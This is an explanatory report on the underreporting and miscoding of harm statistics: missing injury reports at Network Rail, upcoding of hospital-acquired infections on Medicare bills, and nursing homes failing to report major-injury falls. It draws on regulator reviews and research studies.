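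A firm might report 10 severe and 30 moderate injuries in one year, or three moderate injuries for every severe one, and then 8 of each a few years later. Severe injuries have fallen by 20%. If safety has improved equally for both kinds of injury, moderate injuries should also have fallen by about 20%, to 24. That leaves 16 moderate injuries unaccounted for, two-thirds of the expected number. The reported total has fallen by 60%, from 40 to 16, but the real fall was probably nearer 20%.

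The firm might instead have become especially good at preventing moderate injuries. Network Rail's directors believed something like this about their company. They had issued better gloves and banned Stanley knives for stripping cables, which would prevent more cuts than crushed limbs.

That explanation can be checked against the slightest injuries, which better gloves should also reduce. Between early 2005/06 and the end of 2009/10, the number of over-three-day injuries for each major injury fell from about three to about one, while the number of injuries too slight to report rose from about 14 to 18. It is hard to think of a safety measure that would prevent only the over-three-day injuries. Moving injuries to just below the reporting threshold would produce this pattern, although a drive to report more minor accidents may also have contributed to the rise.

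The ratio also fell at different times in the Maintenance division, which relied mostly on Network Rail's own staff, and in Infrastructure Projects, which relied mostly on contractors.

| Period | Over-three-day injuries per major injury, Maintenance | Over-three-day injuries per major injury, Infrastructure Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
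| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Mid to late 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Network Rail began judging contractors by their accident rates in 2004/05, and the ratio in Infrastructure Projects was low by the next year. In Maintenance, it stayed near three until the company introduced safety league tables in October 2007. The ratio recovered in 2010, after Network Rail briefed its staff and contractors on what RIDDOR required.

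### How many reports were missing

To estimate the number of missing reports, RSSB assumed that the ratio should have been 3:1, based on Network Rail's older figures, similar industries and the level after the briefing. On that assumption, about 480 reports were missing from Infrastructure Projects over five years and 112 from Maintenance over the last two. Using 2.7:1, the actual ratio after the briefing, gave a total of about 500. RSSB put the number at 500 to 600, or 37% to 42% of the over-three-day injuries that the two divisions should have reported. For the whole company, the estimate was 27% to 34%.

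The uncertainty is wider than this range, which reflects only the choice between ratios of 2.7 and 3. Construction employers reported about two over-three-day injuries for each major one, and the same calculation with a 2:1 ratio would bring the estimate below 300. That estimate is probably too low, since construction firms also fail to report some injuries. Among London Underground's track and signal staff, the ratio was 31:1 in one year and 5:1 in the next, so it can vary greatly in a small workforce.

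Network Rail also went back through five years of files and found a net 76 additional over-three-day injuries. The records often lacked the necessary details, and too much time had passed to ask the people involved. Most of the missing injuries can therefore only be inferred from a gap in the statistics.

The files contained errors in major injuries too. Network Rail had reported 11 major injuries among its own staff to ORR as over-three-day injuries. Such errors make the ratio look healthier because they add to the moderate injuries and subtract from the severe ones.

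The figures from after the briefing may be the best evidence of what had gone wrong. Over six four-week periods in 2010, the workforce recorded 801 injuries below the "major" level, of which 82 were reportable. In the same part of 2009, it had recorded 835, of which 32 were reportable. The total hardly changed, so many of the missing injuries had probably been recorded already, but in the wrong category.

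The increase varied widely by region. Reportable injuries rose from 4 to 29 in London North West but only from 10 to 14 in London North Eastern. Every region used the same form, so the form alone can't explain the difference. Chance might explain some of it, and so might local misunderstandings, since managers mostly learned the reporting rules by word of mouth.

### What it cost to report an injury

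Network Rail's main safety measure was the accident frequency rate, the number of reportable injuries and deaths per 100,000 hours worked. The rate did not account for severity, so a reportable sprain raised it as much as a death.

Network Rail lowered its target each year, and missing reports made the next target harder to meet. It believed its 2009/10 rate was 0.159 and set the following year's target at 0.150, a cut of 6%. Adding the injuries it later identified raised the 2009/10 rate to 0.18, so meeting the new target required a cut of 17%.

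Maintenance staff told RSSB that they took little notice of the rate itself. They were more aware of the certificates given for going 100, 200, 300 or 365 days without a reportable injury, with fleeces and mugs added for a full year. As with American prizes for injury-free crews, everyone on a team could lose out if one member had a reportable injury. Depots also posted lists of how many days each manager's team had gone without an injury, which some staff saw as "naming and shaming".

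The certificates counted towards the league tables, which ranked about 40 maintenance units. Under the 2008/09 rules, a unit lost 50 points for an over-three-day injury and earned 5 for reporting an accident with no lost time. It could recover the 50 points by writing a good report on the accident, but a lost certificate was harder to recover. In 2009/10, an average unit could lose 4,300 points for one reportable injury that spoiled a full year's record. Managers of the ten lowest-ranked units had to explain themselves to the maintenance director. When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 table without the injury measures, one unit fell from 29th place to 38th, so a clean injury record had kept it out of the bottom ten.

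After a reportable accident, the injured worker's section manager had to travel to London to see the same director. The meetings seem to have been group discussions of safety, but managers expected a reprimand. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

Injured workers had their own reasons not to report injuries. Three absences within six months could start a disciplinary process that ended in dismissal. Managers could exclude absences caused by accidents from the count, and said they normally did, but many workers didn't know this. Others feared that if they reported an injury, they would lose overtime, get worse shifts or be picked for redundancy. Workers could avoid these risks by continuing to work while injured, with colleagues covering for them.

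Contractors risked losing work. In 2006, Network Rail suspended Carillion, a large contractor, from bidding over its safety performance. Many in the industry believed the reason was a high accident rate, and some thought Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly. A smaller contractor might have only one or two reportable injuries a year, so a single report could put it over its target.

Many people working for contractors had no guaranteed hours. After an accident, a contractor might test everyone nearby for drugs and alcohol and send them home without pay for up to ten days while it waited for the results. Reporting a sprain could therefore cost a whole gang more than a week's wages.

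Some contractors also lowered their rates by increasing the hours they counted. Three injuries in a million hours give a rate of 0.30 per 100,000 hours, but if the contractor credits the project with another 500,000 hours from elsewhere, the rate falls to 0.20. Network Rail's *KPI definitions* (2009) listed office hours and paid travelling time alongside hours on site, so the calculation already included a lot of low-risk time. An auditor who checked only the injury reports would miss this.

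### Whether bonuses were to blame

Network Rail based directors' bonuses on measures such as costs and passenger satisfaction, and a pay committee could then adjust them for safety. No bonus at the company depended directly on the accident rate. For 2009/10, a year in which one employee and two contractors died, the committee cut the award by a fifth, mainly because of safety. It also noted progress on safety, including a 30% fall in the accident rate that was partly false.

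RSSB concluded that bonuses had not been a significant cause. It reasoned that correct reporting would have changed the directors' awards little or not at all, because the committee had given the most weight to the deaths. On the industry's scale of harm, 200 over-three-day injuries equal one death, so the missing reports would have raised the year's total harm by only about 5.5%.

This is good evidence about Network Rail's directors but much weaker evidence about contractors. Four track renewal companies shared a pot of money according to a scorecard that included the accident rate, and a worse rate could cost one of them perhaps £100,000 in a good year. Someone from another contractor said one reportable accident cut its company bonus by 10% to 15%. RSSB could not review all the contractors' bonus schemes, and about 80% of the missing reports were in Infrastructure Projects, where contractors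 did most of the work.

### Deliberate, but apparently not ordered

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate. Workers decided not to report injuries they knew were reportable, local managers discouraged them from reporting, and some contractors had an unwritten policy against it. Some line managers kept the notice about RSSB's confidential reporting line from their staff. RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries or misread the rules.

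"Most" was a judgment based on interviews, which were not a representative sample, and RSSB did not count how many reports were missing for each reason. The steady total before and after the briefing fits misclassification better than workers not reporting injuries. It doesn't show whether the misclassification was deliberate, because a manager who had been relabelling injuries on purpose had good reason to stop once ORR and Unite were watching. Injuries that workers never mentioned would be missing from both years' totals.

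Some reports were lost before they reached the national database. For a 2009 study, eight contractors supplied 3,316 incidents from their own databases. Only a third of these were in the national database, although most of the rest should have been. In some cases, the contractors had passed incidents on to people who never entered them.

The directors could have noticed earlier. ORR had mentioned the falling ratio in its annual papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09, but did not highlight the problem or ask for action. Network Rail did not audit its injury data or consider whether certificates and league tables might discourage reporting. When directors welcome a falling injury figure without checking it, the figure can end up false even if they never ask for underreporting.

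In its public response, Network Rail (2011) accepted that the under-reporting was significant and promised to improve its safety culture. It put the share of missing reports at "around 34%", the top of the company-wide range, and did not mention the higher estimate for the two divisions at fault. It also said the review had found no link to executive bonuses, although RSSB had described an indirect link that it did not consider significant.

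### Changes to targets and reporting

Network Rail removed injuries and injury-free certificates from the 2010/11 league table, leaving only positive actions to be scored. From January 2011, when a worker returned within three days of an accident, both the worker and the manager had to state whether the injury prevented any normal duties. The company also began tracking the injury ratio at its 15 largest contractors and sharing the results with ORR.

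RSSB recommended that Network Rail go further by continuing to measure accident rates but no longer using them as targets or in bonuses and personal objectives. It also recommended that people independent of the managers concerned audit the data. It advised against treating a 3:1 ratio as a fixed standard, because risks differ between types of work.

Outside auditors from the engineering firm Arup followed up by checking RIDDOR reporting, at first only at the main contractors. Arup's *Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk* (2012) extended the check to subcontractors and labour suppliers. ORR thought the same weak procedures and culture might also have affected reports of work-related illness, which the review had not covered.

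Reports of near misses remained scarce. Gareth Llewellyn, who was in charge of safety at Network Rail, said the company received 1,200 reports of near misses or close calls in 2011, compared with about 35,000 a year at the oil company Shell, according to RailStaff's *…a handful of rules together with the right Safety Culture* (2012). The comparison is crude because the companies differ in size and type of work, but it suggests that better reporting of injuries had not yet made people comfortable reporting everything else.

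In January 2011 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, was also preparing to consult on raising the RIDDOR threshold from three days to seven. The change would simplify reporting, but RSSB expected it to reduce reported injuries considerably. It would also lower the ratio of moderate to major injuries at every company, including those that reported everything, so anyone using the ratio to look for missing reports would need a new baseline.

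## Hospital infections and other patient harm in the United States

At Network Rail, an injury could drop out of the accident rate if someone recorded three days off normal duties instead of four. In American hospitals, whether an infection counts depends on when it started. Only infections that patients catch in the hospital count against it, and the hospital's own staff usually decide which ones those are.

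*Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Bastani, Goh and Bayati) cites estimates that about 1 in 25 hospital patients has a hospital-acquired infection on any given day, and that these infections kill about 75,000 patients a year. Better clinical practice can prevent most of these infections. Since 2008 Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, has tried to make hospitals pay for infections they could have prevented. Medicare can't observe the infections itself, so it relies on hospitals' bills and reports.

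### One field on the hospital's bill

Medicare pays a hospital a flat amount for each stay. Coders, the staff who translate medical records into billing codes, enter the patient's diagnoses, and software sorts the stay into a payment group. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) explains that each group has a weight, which Medicare multiplies by the hospital's base rate. A complicating diagnosis can move the stay into a group with a higher weight. Before 2008, this included complications the hospital had caused, so Medicare sometimes paid a hospital more because a patient had caught an infection there.

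The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 required Medicare to change this, according to *Chief nursing officers' perspectives on Medicare's hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy* (Wald, Richard and colleagues, 2012). Since October 1, 2008, Medicare has not paid extra for certain conditions that it considers reasonably preventable, unless the patient already had them on arrival. Coders record whether the patient did in a field called *present on admission*. An infection typically counts as present on admission if the hospital detects it within 48 hours of admission.

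Suppose a woman enters the hospital on a Monday with pneumonia, and staff give her a urinary catheter. On Thursday evening she develops a fever, and a urine culture shows an infection. She has no other complicating condition. This example uses an invented base rate of $6,000 and invented weights of 1.0 for pneumonia alone and 1.4 for pneumonia with a complication.

| What the coder enters for the infection | Medicare pays | Counts as hospital-acquired |
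| --- | --- | --- |
| Not present on admission | $6,000 | Yes |
| Present on admission | $8,400 | No |
| Nothing | $6,000 | No |

The entry in the top row is correct, because the infection appeared on the fourth day, but it is not the best one for the hospital. Marking the infection as present on admission would earn the hospital $2,400 and keep the infection out of its count. Leaving it off the bill would earn nothing extra but would also keep the count down.

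The case is harder if a nurse noted a slight fever on Tuesday and nobody ordered a culture until Thursday. Coders have to work from doctors' notes, not nurses' notes, so they may not know about the fever. Bastani and colleagues say that coders should, in principle, treat unclear cases as hospital-acquired.

Often the field makes no difference to the payment. If the woman also had kidney failure, that could put her in the higher group, and Medicare would pay $8,400 whatever the coder did with the infection. In *Centers for medicare and medicaid services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, Calderwood, Kawai and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 65 million Medicare stays from 2007 to 2011 for urinary infections from catheters and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein. When hospitals coded such an infection as acquired in hospital, the new rule changed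 the payment for only 5.7% of stays with a urinary infection and 0.4% of those with a bloodstream infection.

In October 2014, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, added a stronger penalty. It now cuts payments to the quarter of hospitals that score worst on hospital-acquired conditions, according to *Non-Culture Diagnostics for Invasive Candidiasis*, a paper on tests for a fungal infection. The cut is 1%, according to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), by the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). A hospital that receives $200 million a year from Medicare would lose $2 million. The penalty always falls on the worst quarter, so a hospital that reports honestly can be penalized because other hospitals have lowered their counts.

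For fiscal year 2018, five of the six measures behind the score were infection rates that hospitals reported to a network run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The present-on-admission field on the bill doesn't determine those rates. But the CDC's definitions also distinguish infections that were present on admission, so hospital staff make much the same judgment when they report to the network.

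### Strict states and lax states

Billing data don't show whether an infection coded as present on admission really was present then, so Bastani and colleagues looked for wrong codes by comparing hospitals under different state laws. They define *upcoding* as any misreport of a hospital-acquired infection that raises a hospital's payment or spares it a penalty, whether it is gaming or an honest mistake.

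By January 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report some kinds of harm to the state. These laws set no payment penalty for high infection rates, but states could audit hospitals and fine them for deliberate misreporting. The researchers called a state strict if it asked for at least two of three details: a number identifying the patient's record or bill, a detailed description of the event, and its cause. Eight states qualified: Connecticut, Florida, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Having to give these details should make it harder for a hospital to misreport an infection, including on its Medicare bills.

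The researchers used a random 5% sample of Medicare patients and compared their hospital stays in 2009 and 2010. These are the numbers of central-line and urinary-catheter infections before any adjustment for differences between patients:

| States | Stays in the sample | Coded present on admission, per 10,000 stays | Coded hospital-acquired, per 10,000 stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 230,794 | 66 | 8.6 |
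| All others | 690,743 | 85 | 7.8 |

Hospitals in the lax states reported more infections on arrival and slightly fewer acquired in hospital. Sicker patients wouldn't explain both differences, because patients who are prone to infection should also catch more infections in hospital. Better care seems unlikely to explain the lower number acquired in hospital, because the strict states' hospitals scored better on almost every published measure of quality. For example, they removed urinary catheters on time after 87.8% of operations, compared with 85.6% elsewhere. They were also better at completing urgent tasks on time, which suggests they weren't overlooking infections in new arrivals.

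After adjusting for patients' age, medical history, diagnoses and neighborhood, the researchers estimated that strict rules were associated with 12 fewer infections coded as present on arrival per 10,000 stays and 5 more coded as acquired in hospital. They had been looking for this pattern because accurate codes should show the opposite if hospitals in the strict states give better care and are better at spotting infections on arrival.

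The remaining innocent explanation was that a state with a bad infection problem might pass a strict law because of it, and its hospitals would then truthfully report more infections. To address this, the researchers used *instrumental variables*, which are factors that influence how strict a state's rules are but have no other connection with infections. They chose three indices of government spending, taxes and labor regulation. States with high taxes and tight labor rules also tend to regulate hospitals more strictly, but presumably not because their patients catch more infections.

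The researchers first predicted how strict each state would be from the three indices and their other data. They then compared hospital-acquired infections with predicted strictness instead of actual strictness. If a state had passed a strict law only because of its infections, the indices would not predict that law, so it should have little influence on the result. The researchers didn't use this method for infections on arrival because, as far as they knew, no state agency had collected data on them that could have prompted a law.

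The indices could still be linked to infections in some other way. All three produced consistent results, which is reassuring, but they could all be biased in the same direction. The researchers argue that any such bias would probably hide upcoding, since richer states tend to have better hospitals and so fewer infections to report.

The finding on hospital-acquired infections depends heavily on these adjustments. The unadjusted difference is less than 1 infection per 10,000 stays, while the final estimate is about 5. The difference in infections on arrival is clearer in the raw data, at 18 per 10,000 stays, and falls to 12 after adjustment.

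The argument also assumes that hospitals in strict states are at least as accurate as other hospitals in recording infections that patients already had when admitted. Coders in strict states may be overcautious and mark doubtful cases as hospital-acquired because a state auditor might check. Some of the contradiction would then come from mistakes in those states, not from upcoding in the others.

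### Ten thousand infections and $200 million

To estimate the amount of upcoding, Bastani and colleagues assumed that their adjustments had removed all relevant differences between patients. Under that assumption, any remaining excess of infections recorded as present on arrival in the lax states consists of miscoded hospital-acquired infections. They calculated the excess separately for each type of infection and multiplied it by the 6.9 million relevant stays a year in those states.

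| Infection | Upcoded cases a year (95% range) | Assumed cost per case | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central line | 1,561 (99 to 3,023) | $110,800 | $173 million |
| Urinary catheter | 9,256 (5,871 to 12,641) | $2,950 | $27 million |

The total is 10,817 cases, or 18.5% of the 58,520 infections that hospitals in the lax states coded as present on admission each year. The researchers call this estimate conservative because it assumes strict states had no upcoding. It could still be too high if patients in the lax states were more prone to infection in ways that billing data don't show. Their main analysis, which combined the two infections, found an excess of 12.1 per 10,000 stays, which is about 8,400 cases over the same number of stays.

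The cost is much less certain. Central-line infections account for 14% of the cases but 87% of the estimated cost, and their cost could be anywhere from $2.2 million to $989 million. The cost per case comes from a study of how much infections add to the cost of care, but Medicare pays a flat amount that often doesn't change when a patient gets an infection. If the upcoded cases resembled those that Calderwood and colleagues studied, correct codes would have changed the payment for only about 530 of the 10,817 stays. Medicare therefore probably overpaid by far less than $200 million.

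### Clerical errors, paper records and a new field

HHS OIG had certified coders check the field for a national sample of 780 Medicare patients hospitalized in October 2008, the first month of the new payment rule. Hospitals had filled it in wrongly for 3% of 5,491 diagnoses, and 18% of the claims contained at least one error. About a third of the errors concerned conditions exempt from the field, and about a fifth concerned chronic or slowly developing conditions. These errors look more like mistakes by people learning a new form than like gaming.

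But the review covered every kind of diagnosis, and the penalized infections are rare. At the rates hospitals coded them in the two larger studies, a sample of 780 patients would contain about two to seven. If hospitals had miscoded a fifth of these, the reviewers would have found about one case or none. So a low overall error rate is compatible with the much higher one that Bastani and colleagues estimate for two specific infections. They cite another manual review, from a single health system at the University of Michigan, which found that in 18 of 80 records of urinary-catheter infections (22.5%), coders had wrongly marked the infection as present on admission.

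The strongest evidence for an innocent explanation comes from hospitals with electronic records. Gowrisankaran and colleagues used all Medicare inpatient claims from 2005 to 2009 to compare hospitals that had adopted them with hospitals that had not. Once the new penalty began, hospitals with electronic records coded relatively more of the penalized conditions, which lowered their revenue, even though billing software can help a hospital inflate its charges. They coded more mainly because they were better at documenting whether a condition was present on admission.

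A hospital that wanted only to maximize its payments would not do this. The finding suggests that accurate coding takes effort, and that hospitals with paper records missed some of these conditions because staff couldn't easily work out when the conditions had begun. It doesn't rule out upcoding elsewhere. If a hospital can't tell when an infection started and its coders tend to assume the patient had it on arrival, the mistakes will favor the hospital, even if nobody there intends to deceive Medicare.

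The most dramatic figures should be read with the most caution. Lagasse reports in *CMS policy to reduce hospital-acquired conditions had minimal impact, research shows* that hospitals coded 6,172 Medicare patients with a urinary-catheter infection in 2007, and that 99.8% of these infections were not marked as present on admission. In 2011 they coded 6,448 patients, and the share not marked as present on admission was 10.7%. The total hardly changed, but the number not marked this way, which counted against hospitals, fell from about 6,160 to about 690. At Network Rail, a steady total with a shift between categories was good evidence that staff had misclassified injuries.

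Medicare began to require the present-on-admission field only in October 2007, so for most of that year hospitals did not have to report whether a patient already had an infection when admitted. The 99.8% figure therefore can't serve as a baseline, and an unknown part of the fall would have happened even if every coder had been careful and honest.

In the years after the policy began, hospitals marked 91% of urinary-catheter infections and 82% of central-line infections as present on admission. These shares are high, but many patients do arrive with such infections. *Epidemiology of Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections Present on Hospital Admission* identified 402 patients in two large medical systems who arrived with a central-line infection in one year. Many had the line for chemotherapy, and half had been in hospital during the previous 30 days. Some may have caught the infection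 during that earlier stay. The present-on-admission code would then be correct, but no hospital would count the infection as its own.

The comparison between states avoids the problem with the 2007 figures because hospitals in both groups used the same field in the same two years. This makes it better evidence of upcoding than the fall from 99.8% to 10.7%, although the fall is easier to explain.

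### Harm that hospitals never logged

All of these studies depend on someone entering the infection on a bill. Hospitals also keep their own systems for recording harm to patients, including staff reports of accidents and software that monitors patients. In July 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* measured how much harm these systems missed.

HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reviewed the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. It found that a quarter of Medicare patients had suffered harm during their stay, ranging from temporary problems to death. In the later study, OIG asked the hospitals whether their systems had captured each event its reviewers had found and, if so, whether they had told anyone outside the hospital.

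| Stage | Harm events |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers found the event in a medical record | 299 |
| The hospital answered questions about it | 266 |
| The hospital's system had captured it | 94 |
| It was captured, and a Medicare or state rule required a report | 15 |
| The hospital made a required report | 5 |

HHS OIG estimated that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of harm events. It couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals could therefore have missed up to 65% of harm events.

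Narrow definitions seem to explain many of the harm events that hospitals missed. For 46% of the missed events, staff didn't consider the event to be harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff described these events as known complications or side effects. For another 16% or 18% (the two outlets differ), the hospital didn't normally record that kind of event, and several hospitals required a record only for serious injury or death. Together, these reasons cover a little over 60% of the missed events, or about 30% of all harm events in the study. These shares are upper limits on the effect of narrow definitions, because HHS OIG says such definitions were often, but not always, the cause.

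Very serious harm can go unrecorded if a hospital classifies it as a known complication. In one case in the sample, a drug for blood clots caused heavy bleeding that left the patient with permanent brain damage. That hospital recorded the event and reported it to the state, but bleeding is a well-known side effect of such drugs, so a hospital that excludes known side effects might never have recorded it.

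Hospitals also said that 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying illness and that 4% involved harm after discharge. They accepted only 8% as events they should have captured.

The system recorded severe harm no more reliably than temporary harm, so a hospital's log is a poor guide even to serious events. The lack of any difference is weak evidence about motive, because someone hiding events to protect the hospital's reputation would have the most reason to hide the worst ones but would also find those the hardest to hide.

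HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals captured 14% of patient harm events. Some of the improvement since then may come from a wider definition of capture, since the 2025 study also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports. Hospitals found 54% of the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring, so relatively few seem to have depended on someone choosing to file a report.

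Hospitals did not act on every event they captured. HHS OIG had enough information about 48 of the captured events to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made changes as a result of 11.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to the authorities. Medicare's rules required them to report nine of the captured infections to the CDC's network, and they reported four. They reported one of the eight events that they were required to report to their states. Two events were reportable to both. The other seven state-reportable events included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to deaths. In one of the latter two, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. When HHS OIG asked, the hospital's staff couldn't confirm whether they had reported the event.

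These numbers are small, and the true reporting rate may be somewhat higher because HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported. But the 15 reportable events include only those that hospitals had captured in their own systems. Events that hospitals missed are unlikely to reach a regulator, and nobody counted how many of them were reportable.

One hospital didn't report an infection with *C. diff*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, because staff judged that it was present on admission, the same judgment hospitals make when they fill in the billing field. The reviewing doctors found that the infection had developed more than three days after the patient arrived. HHS OIG presented the case as an example of confusion about the rules.

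The reviewers relied on the hospitals' own medical records, as OSHA's auditors relied on employers' files. But medical records are probably harder to game than an injury log, because doctors and nurses write them mainly to treat the patient, often before anyone knows there will be an event to report. The records are still incomplete, since they contain no results for tests that doctors didn't order.

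HHS OIG recommended that CMS and another federal agency work with others to agree on common definitions of harm. Both agencies accepted the recommendation, but HHS OIG still lists it as open and unimplemented, and expects updates from CMS in October 2026 and from the other agency in February 2027. HHS OIG also recommended that inspectors give priority to a rule holding hospitals accountable for harm. CMS neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

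### How much of this is deliberate

Bastani and colleagues discussed their results with 17 staff who checked reporting quality at one large hospital. The study did not test intent, but the staff described several ways honest people produce wrong codes. Coders have no medical training and depend on doctors' notes, which are often sparse. Medicare, the CDC's network and the states may each define a hospital-acquired infection differently. Some doctors give antibiotics without first ordering a culture, so nobody can tell afterwards what the patient had or when it began.

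Hospitals can reduce these errors, and this one had hired a large team to do so. But the staff pointed out that employing one person to oversee quality for a year can cost much more than a penalty for an infection. A hospital that decides not to spend the money has chosen to keep a system whose mistakes may save it money, though it hasn't told anyone to lie.

Many hospitals use billing software that searches for the highest possible payment and fills in a better-paid diagnosis, leaving the coder to correct it if it is wrong. If the evidence is unclear and the coder leaves the suggestion alone, the hospital gains even though no one made a false entry by hand. Bastani and colleagues also think that administrators may press coders to resolve doubtful cases in the hospital's favor, but they did not observe this.

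Such pressure does occur elsewhere in hospital billing. Gowrisankaran and colleagues describe an interview from an older study about coding staff who asked a young doctor to change a diagnosis of urinary infection to septicemia, which is much more serious, because the hospital needed the money. Medicare has since required much stricter documentation, and hospitals that submit fraudulent bills risk civil and criminal penalties.

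The 2008 rule put little money at stake, which is a reason to doubt that financial gain explains most of the upcoding. If the correct code usually leaves the payment unchanged, a false one brings in little extra. Reputation may have mattered more, because Medicare also publishes hospitals' infection rates. The 2014 penalty then put more money at stake. *Hospital onset bacteremia and fungemia should be a pay-for performance measure*, a debate among infection specialists, describes infection measures as having become a concern for hospital boards. The comparison between states used data from 2009 and 2010, before that penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty led to more upcoding.

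A sharper test would compare infections within the same hospital. The present-on-admission field changes the payment for some stays but not for others, because a different complication has already put the patient in the highest payment group. Coders who are simply confused should make the same mistakes in both kinds of stay. If coders mark infections as present on admission more often when the field affects the payment, and the patients are otherwise similar, money is probably influencing the codes, either through the coders or through their software.

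## Falls in American nursing homes and the public star ratings

Hospitals that miscoded infections could gain both money and reputation, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The effect of reputation is easier to separate in nursing homes, because for years Medicare published how often each home's residents had serious falls, based on the homes' own reports, but did not tie payments to those rates. A home with a low rate might still earn more by attracting more residents.

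### The assessment form and the fall rate

Nursing home staff assess each resident using a standard form, the Minimum Data Set, when they arrive, every 90 days after that and when they leave. Going into hospital counts as leaving. The home then has 14 days to complete a discharge assessment, according to HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025).

Staff record on the form whether the resident has fallen since the last assessment and whether any falls caused no injury, a minor injury or a major one. Major injuries are broken bones, dislocated joints, closed head injuries with altered consciousness, and subdural hematomas, which are bleeds between the brain and the skull. If staff learn later that a fall was worse than they thought, they should correct the form.

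The published fall rate is the percentage of a home's long-stay residents (those there for more than 100 days) whose assessments show at least one major-injury fall over about a year. A resident who has three such falls counts once. The national average was 3.4% for July 2022 to June 2023. CMS posts each home's rate on Care Compare, a website where families can compare homes. CMS also uses the rate as one of 15 quality measures, which it combines with staffing and inspection results to give each home between one and five stars. Care Compare also shows a fall rate for Medicare-covered stays, which are generally shorter, but that rate doesn't affect the stars.

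### Matching assessments to hospital bills

Suppose a woman living in a nursing home falls on March 3, breaks her hip and goes to hospital the same day. The hospital bills Medicare, with one code for the fracture and another for the fall that caused it. The home files a discharge assessment dated March 3. A researcher with access to both sets of records can find the bill, use the woman's Medicare number to find the assessment, and check whether the home recorded a fall with major injury. The bill is a useful check on the home's reporting because the hospital has little reason to care about the home's rating.

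*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used hospital bills from January 2011 to September 2015 to check how many major-injury falls nursing homes across the country had reported. It included only cases in which the home had recorded sending the resident to hospital and had taken the resident back within a day of the hospital discharge, so the home's staff had every chance to learn the diagnosis. Sanghavi said in UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* that she wanted to leave "little argument about whether a fall should have been reported". The homes had reported 57.5% of the 150,828 major-injury falls the study identified.

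HHS OIG ran a similar check for July 2022 to June 2023. This one also included residents with Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, and those who did not return to the same home. Homes had failed to report 43% of the falls (18,369 of 42,236). The two samples differ, but there is no sign that reporting had improved in the meantime. In a slightly larger set of 42,864 falls, 1,911 residents died during the hospital stay that followed, according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026).

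Both studies covered only falls that led to a hospital admission paid for by Medicare. They can't show how many falls went unreported among residents who returned from an emergency department without being admitted, or who never left the home. Hospital bills contain errors too, as the infection codes did, but those errors probably have little to do with whether a nursing home reported the fall.

CMS had tried a different check in 2014, comparing assessments from 25 volunteer homes with the residents' medical records. In 26% of the assessments reviewed, the two differed on whether a fall had caused a major injury. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that audits like this start from the homes' assessments, so they may miss events missing from the assessments.

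### Which residents and homes had the most missing reports

HHS OIG broke down the unreported falls by type of resident and home:

| Compared by | Higher share unreported | Lower share unreported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of stay | Up to 100 days: 54% | Over 100 days: 27% |
| Age | Under 65: 55% | 85 and over: 38% |
| Sex | Men: 48% | Women: 41% |
| Ownership | For-profit: 45% | Government: 33% |
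| Location | Not rural: 48% | Rural: 31% |
| State or district | Washington, DC: 64% | South Dakota: 21% |

Chains did somewhat worse than independent homes (45% against 41%), and size made little difference.

In the 2011–2015 data, homes also reported a larger share of white residents' falls (59.0%) than of other residents' falls (46.4%). Part of the gap arose because homes with more Black, Hispanic or Asian residents reported a smaller share of everyone's falls. After the researchers adjusted for a home's racial mix, homes were still 4.2 percentage points less likely to report a short-stay Black resident's fall than a white resident's.

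### How unequal reporting can reverse a ranking

Homes with the lowest published fall rates reported a smaller share of their falls. HHS OIG found that homes with a published rate of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital bills, compared with about a third at homes with a rate of 5% or more. One large New York home with five stars and a published rate of 1.3% had reported only three of its 13 falls in the hospital bills.

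Some of this pattern is inevitable. Leaving out a fall lowers a home's rate whatever the reason, so homes with many missing reports will tend to have low rates. To find out whether the published rates mislead families, researchers also need to know how often residents really fall. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, grouped homes by the share of long-stay residents' falls they had reported from 2011 to 2017, and used hospital bills to compare how often residents fell:

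| Share of falls reported | Homes | Average share reported | Falls leading to hospital, per 100 residents | Published fall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 3,928 | 33.0% | 1.2 | 2.63% |
| 50% to 80% | 4,927 | 68.4% | 1.5 | 3.51% |
| Over 80% | 3,813 | 94.3% | 1.3 | 3.71% |

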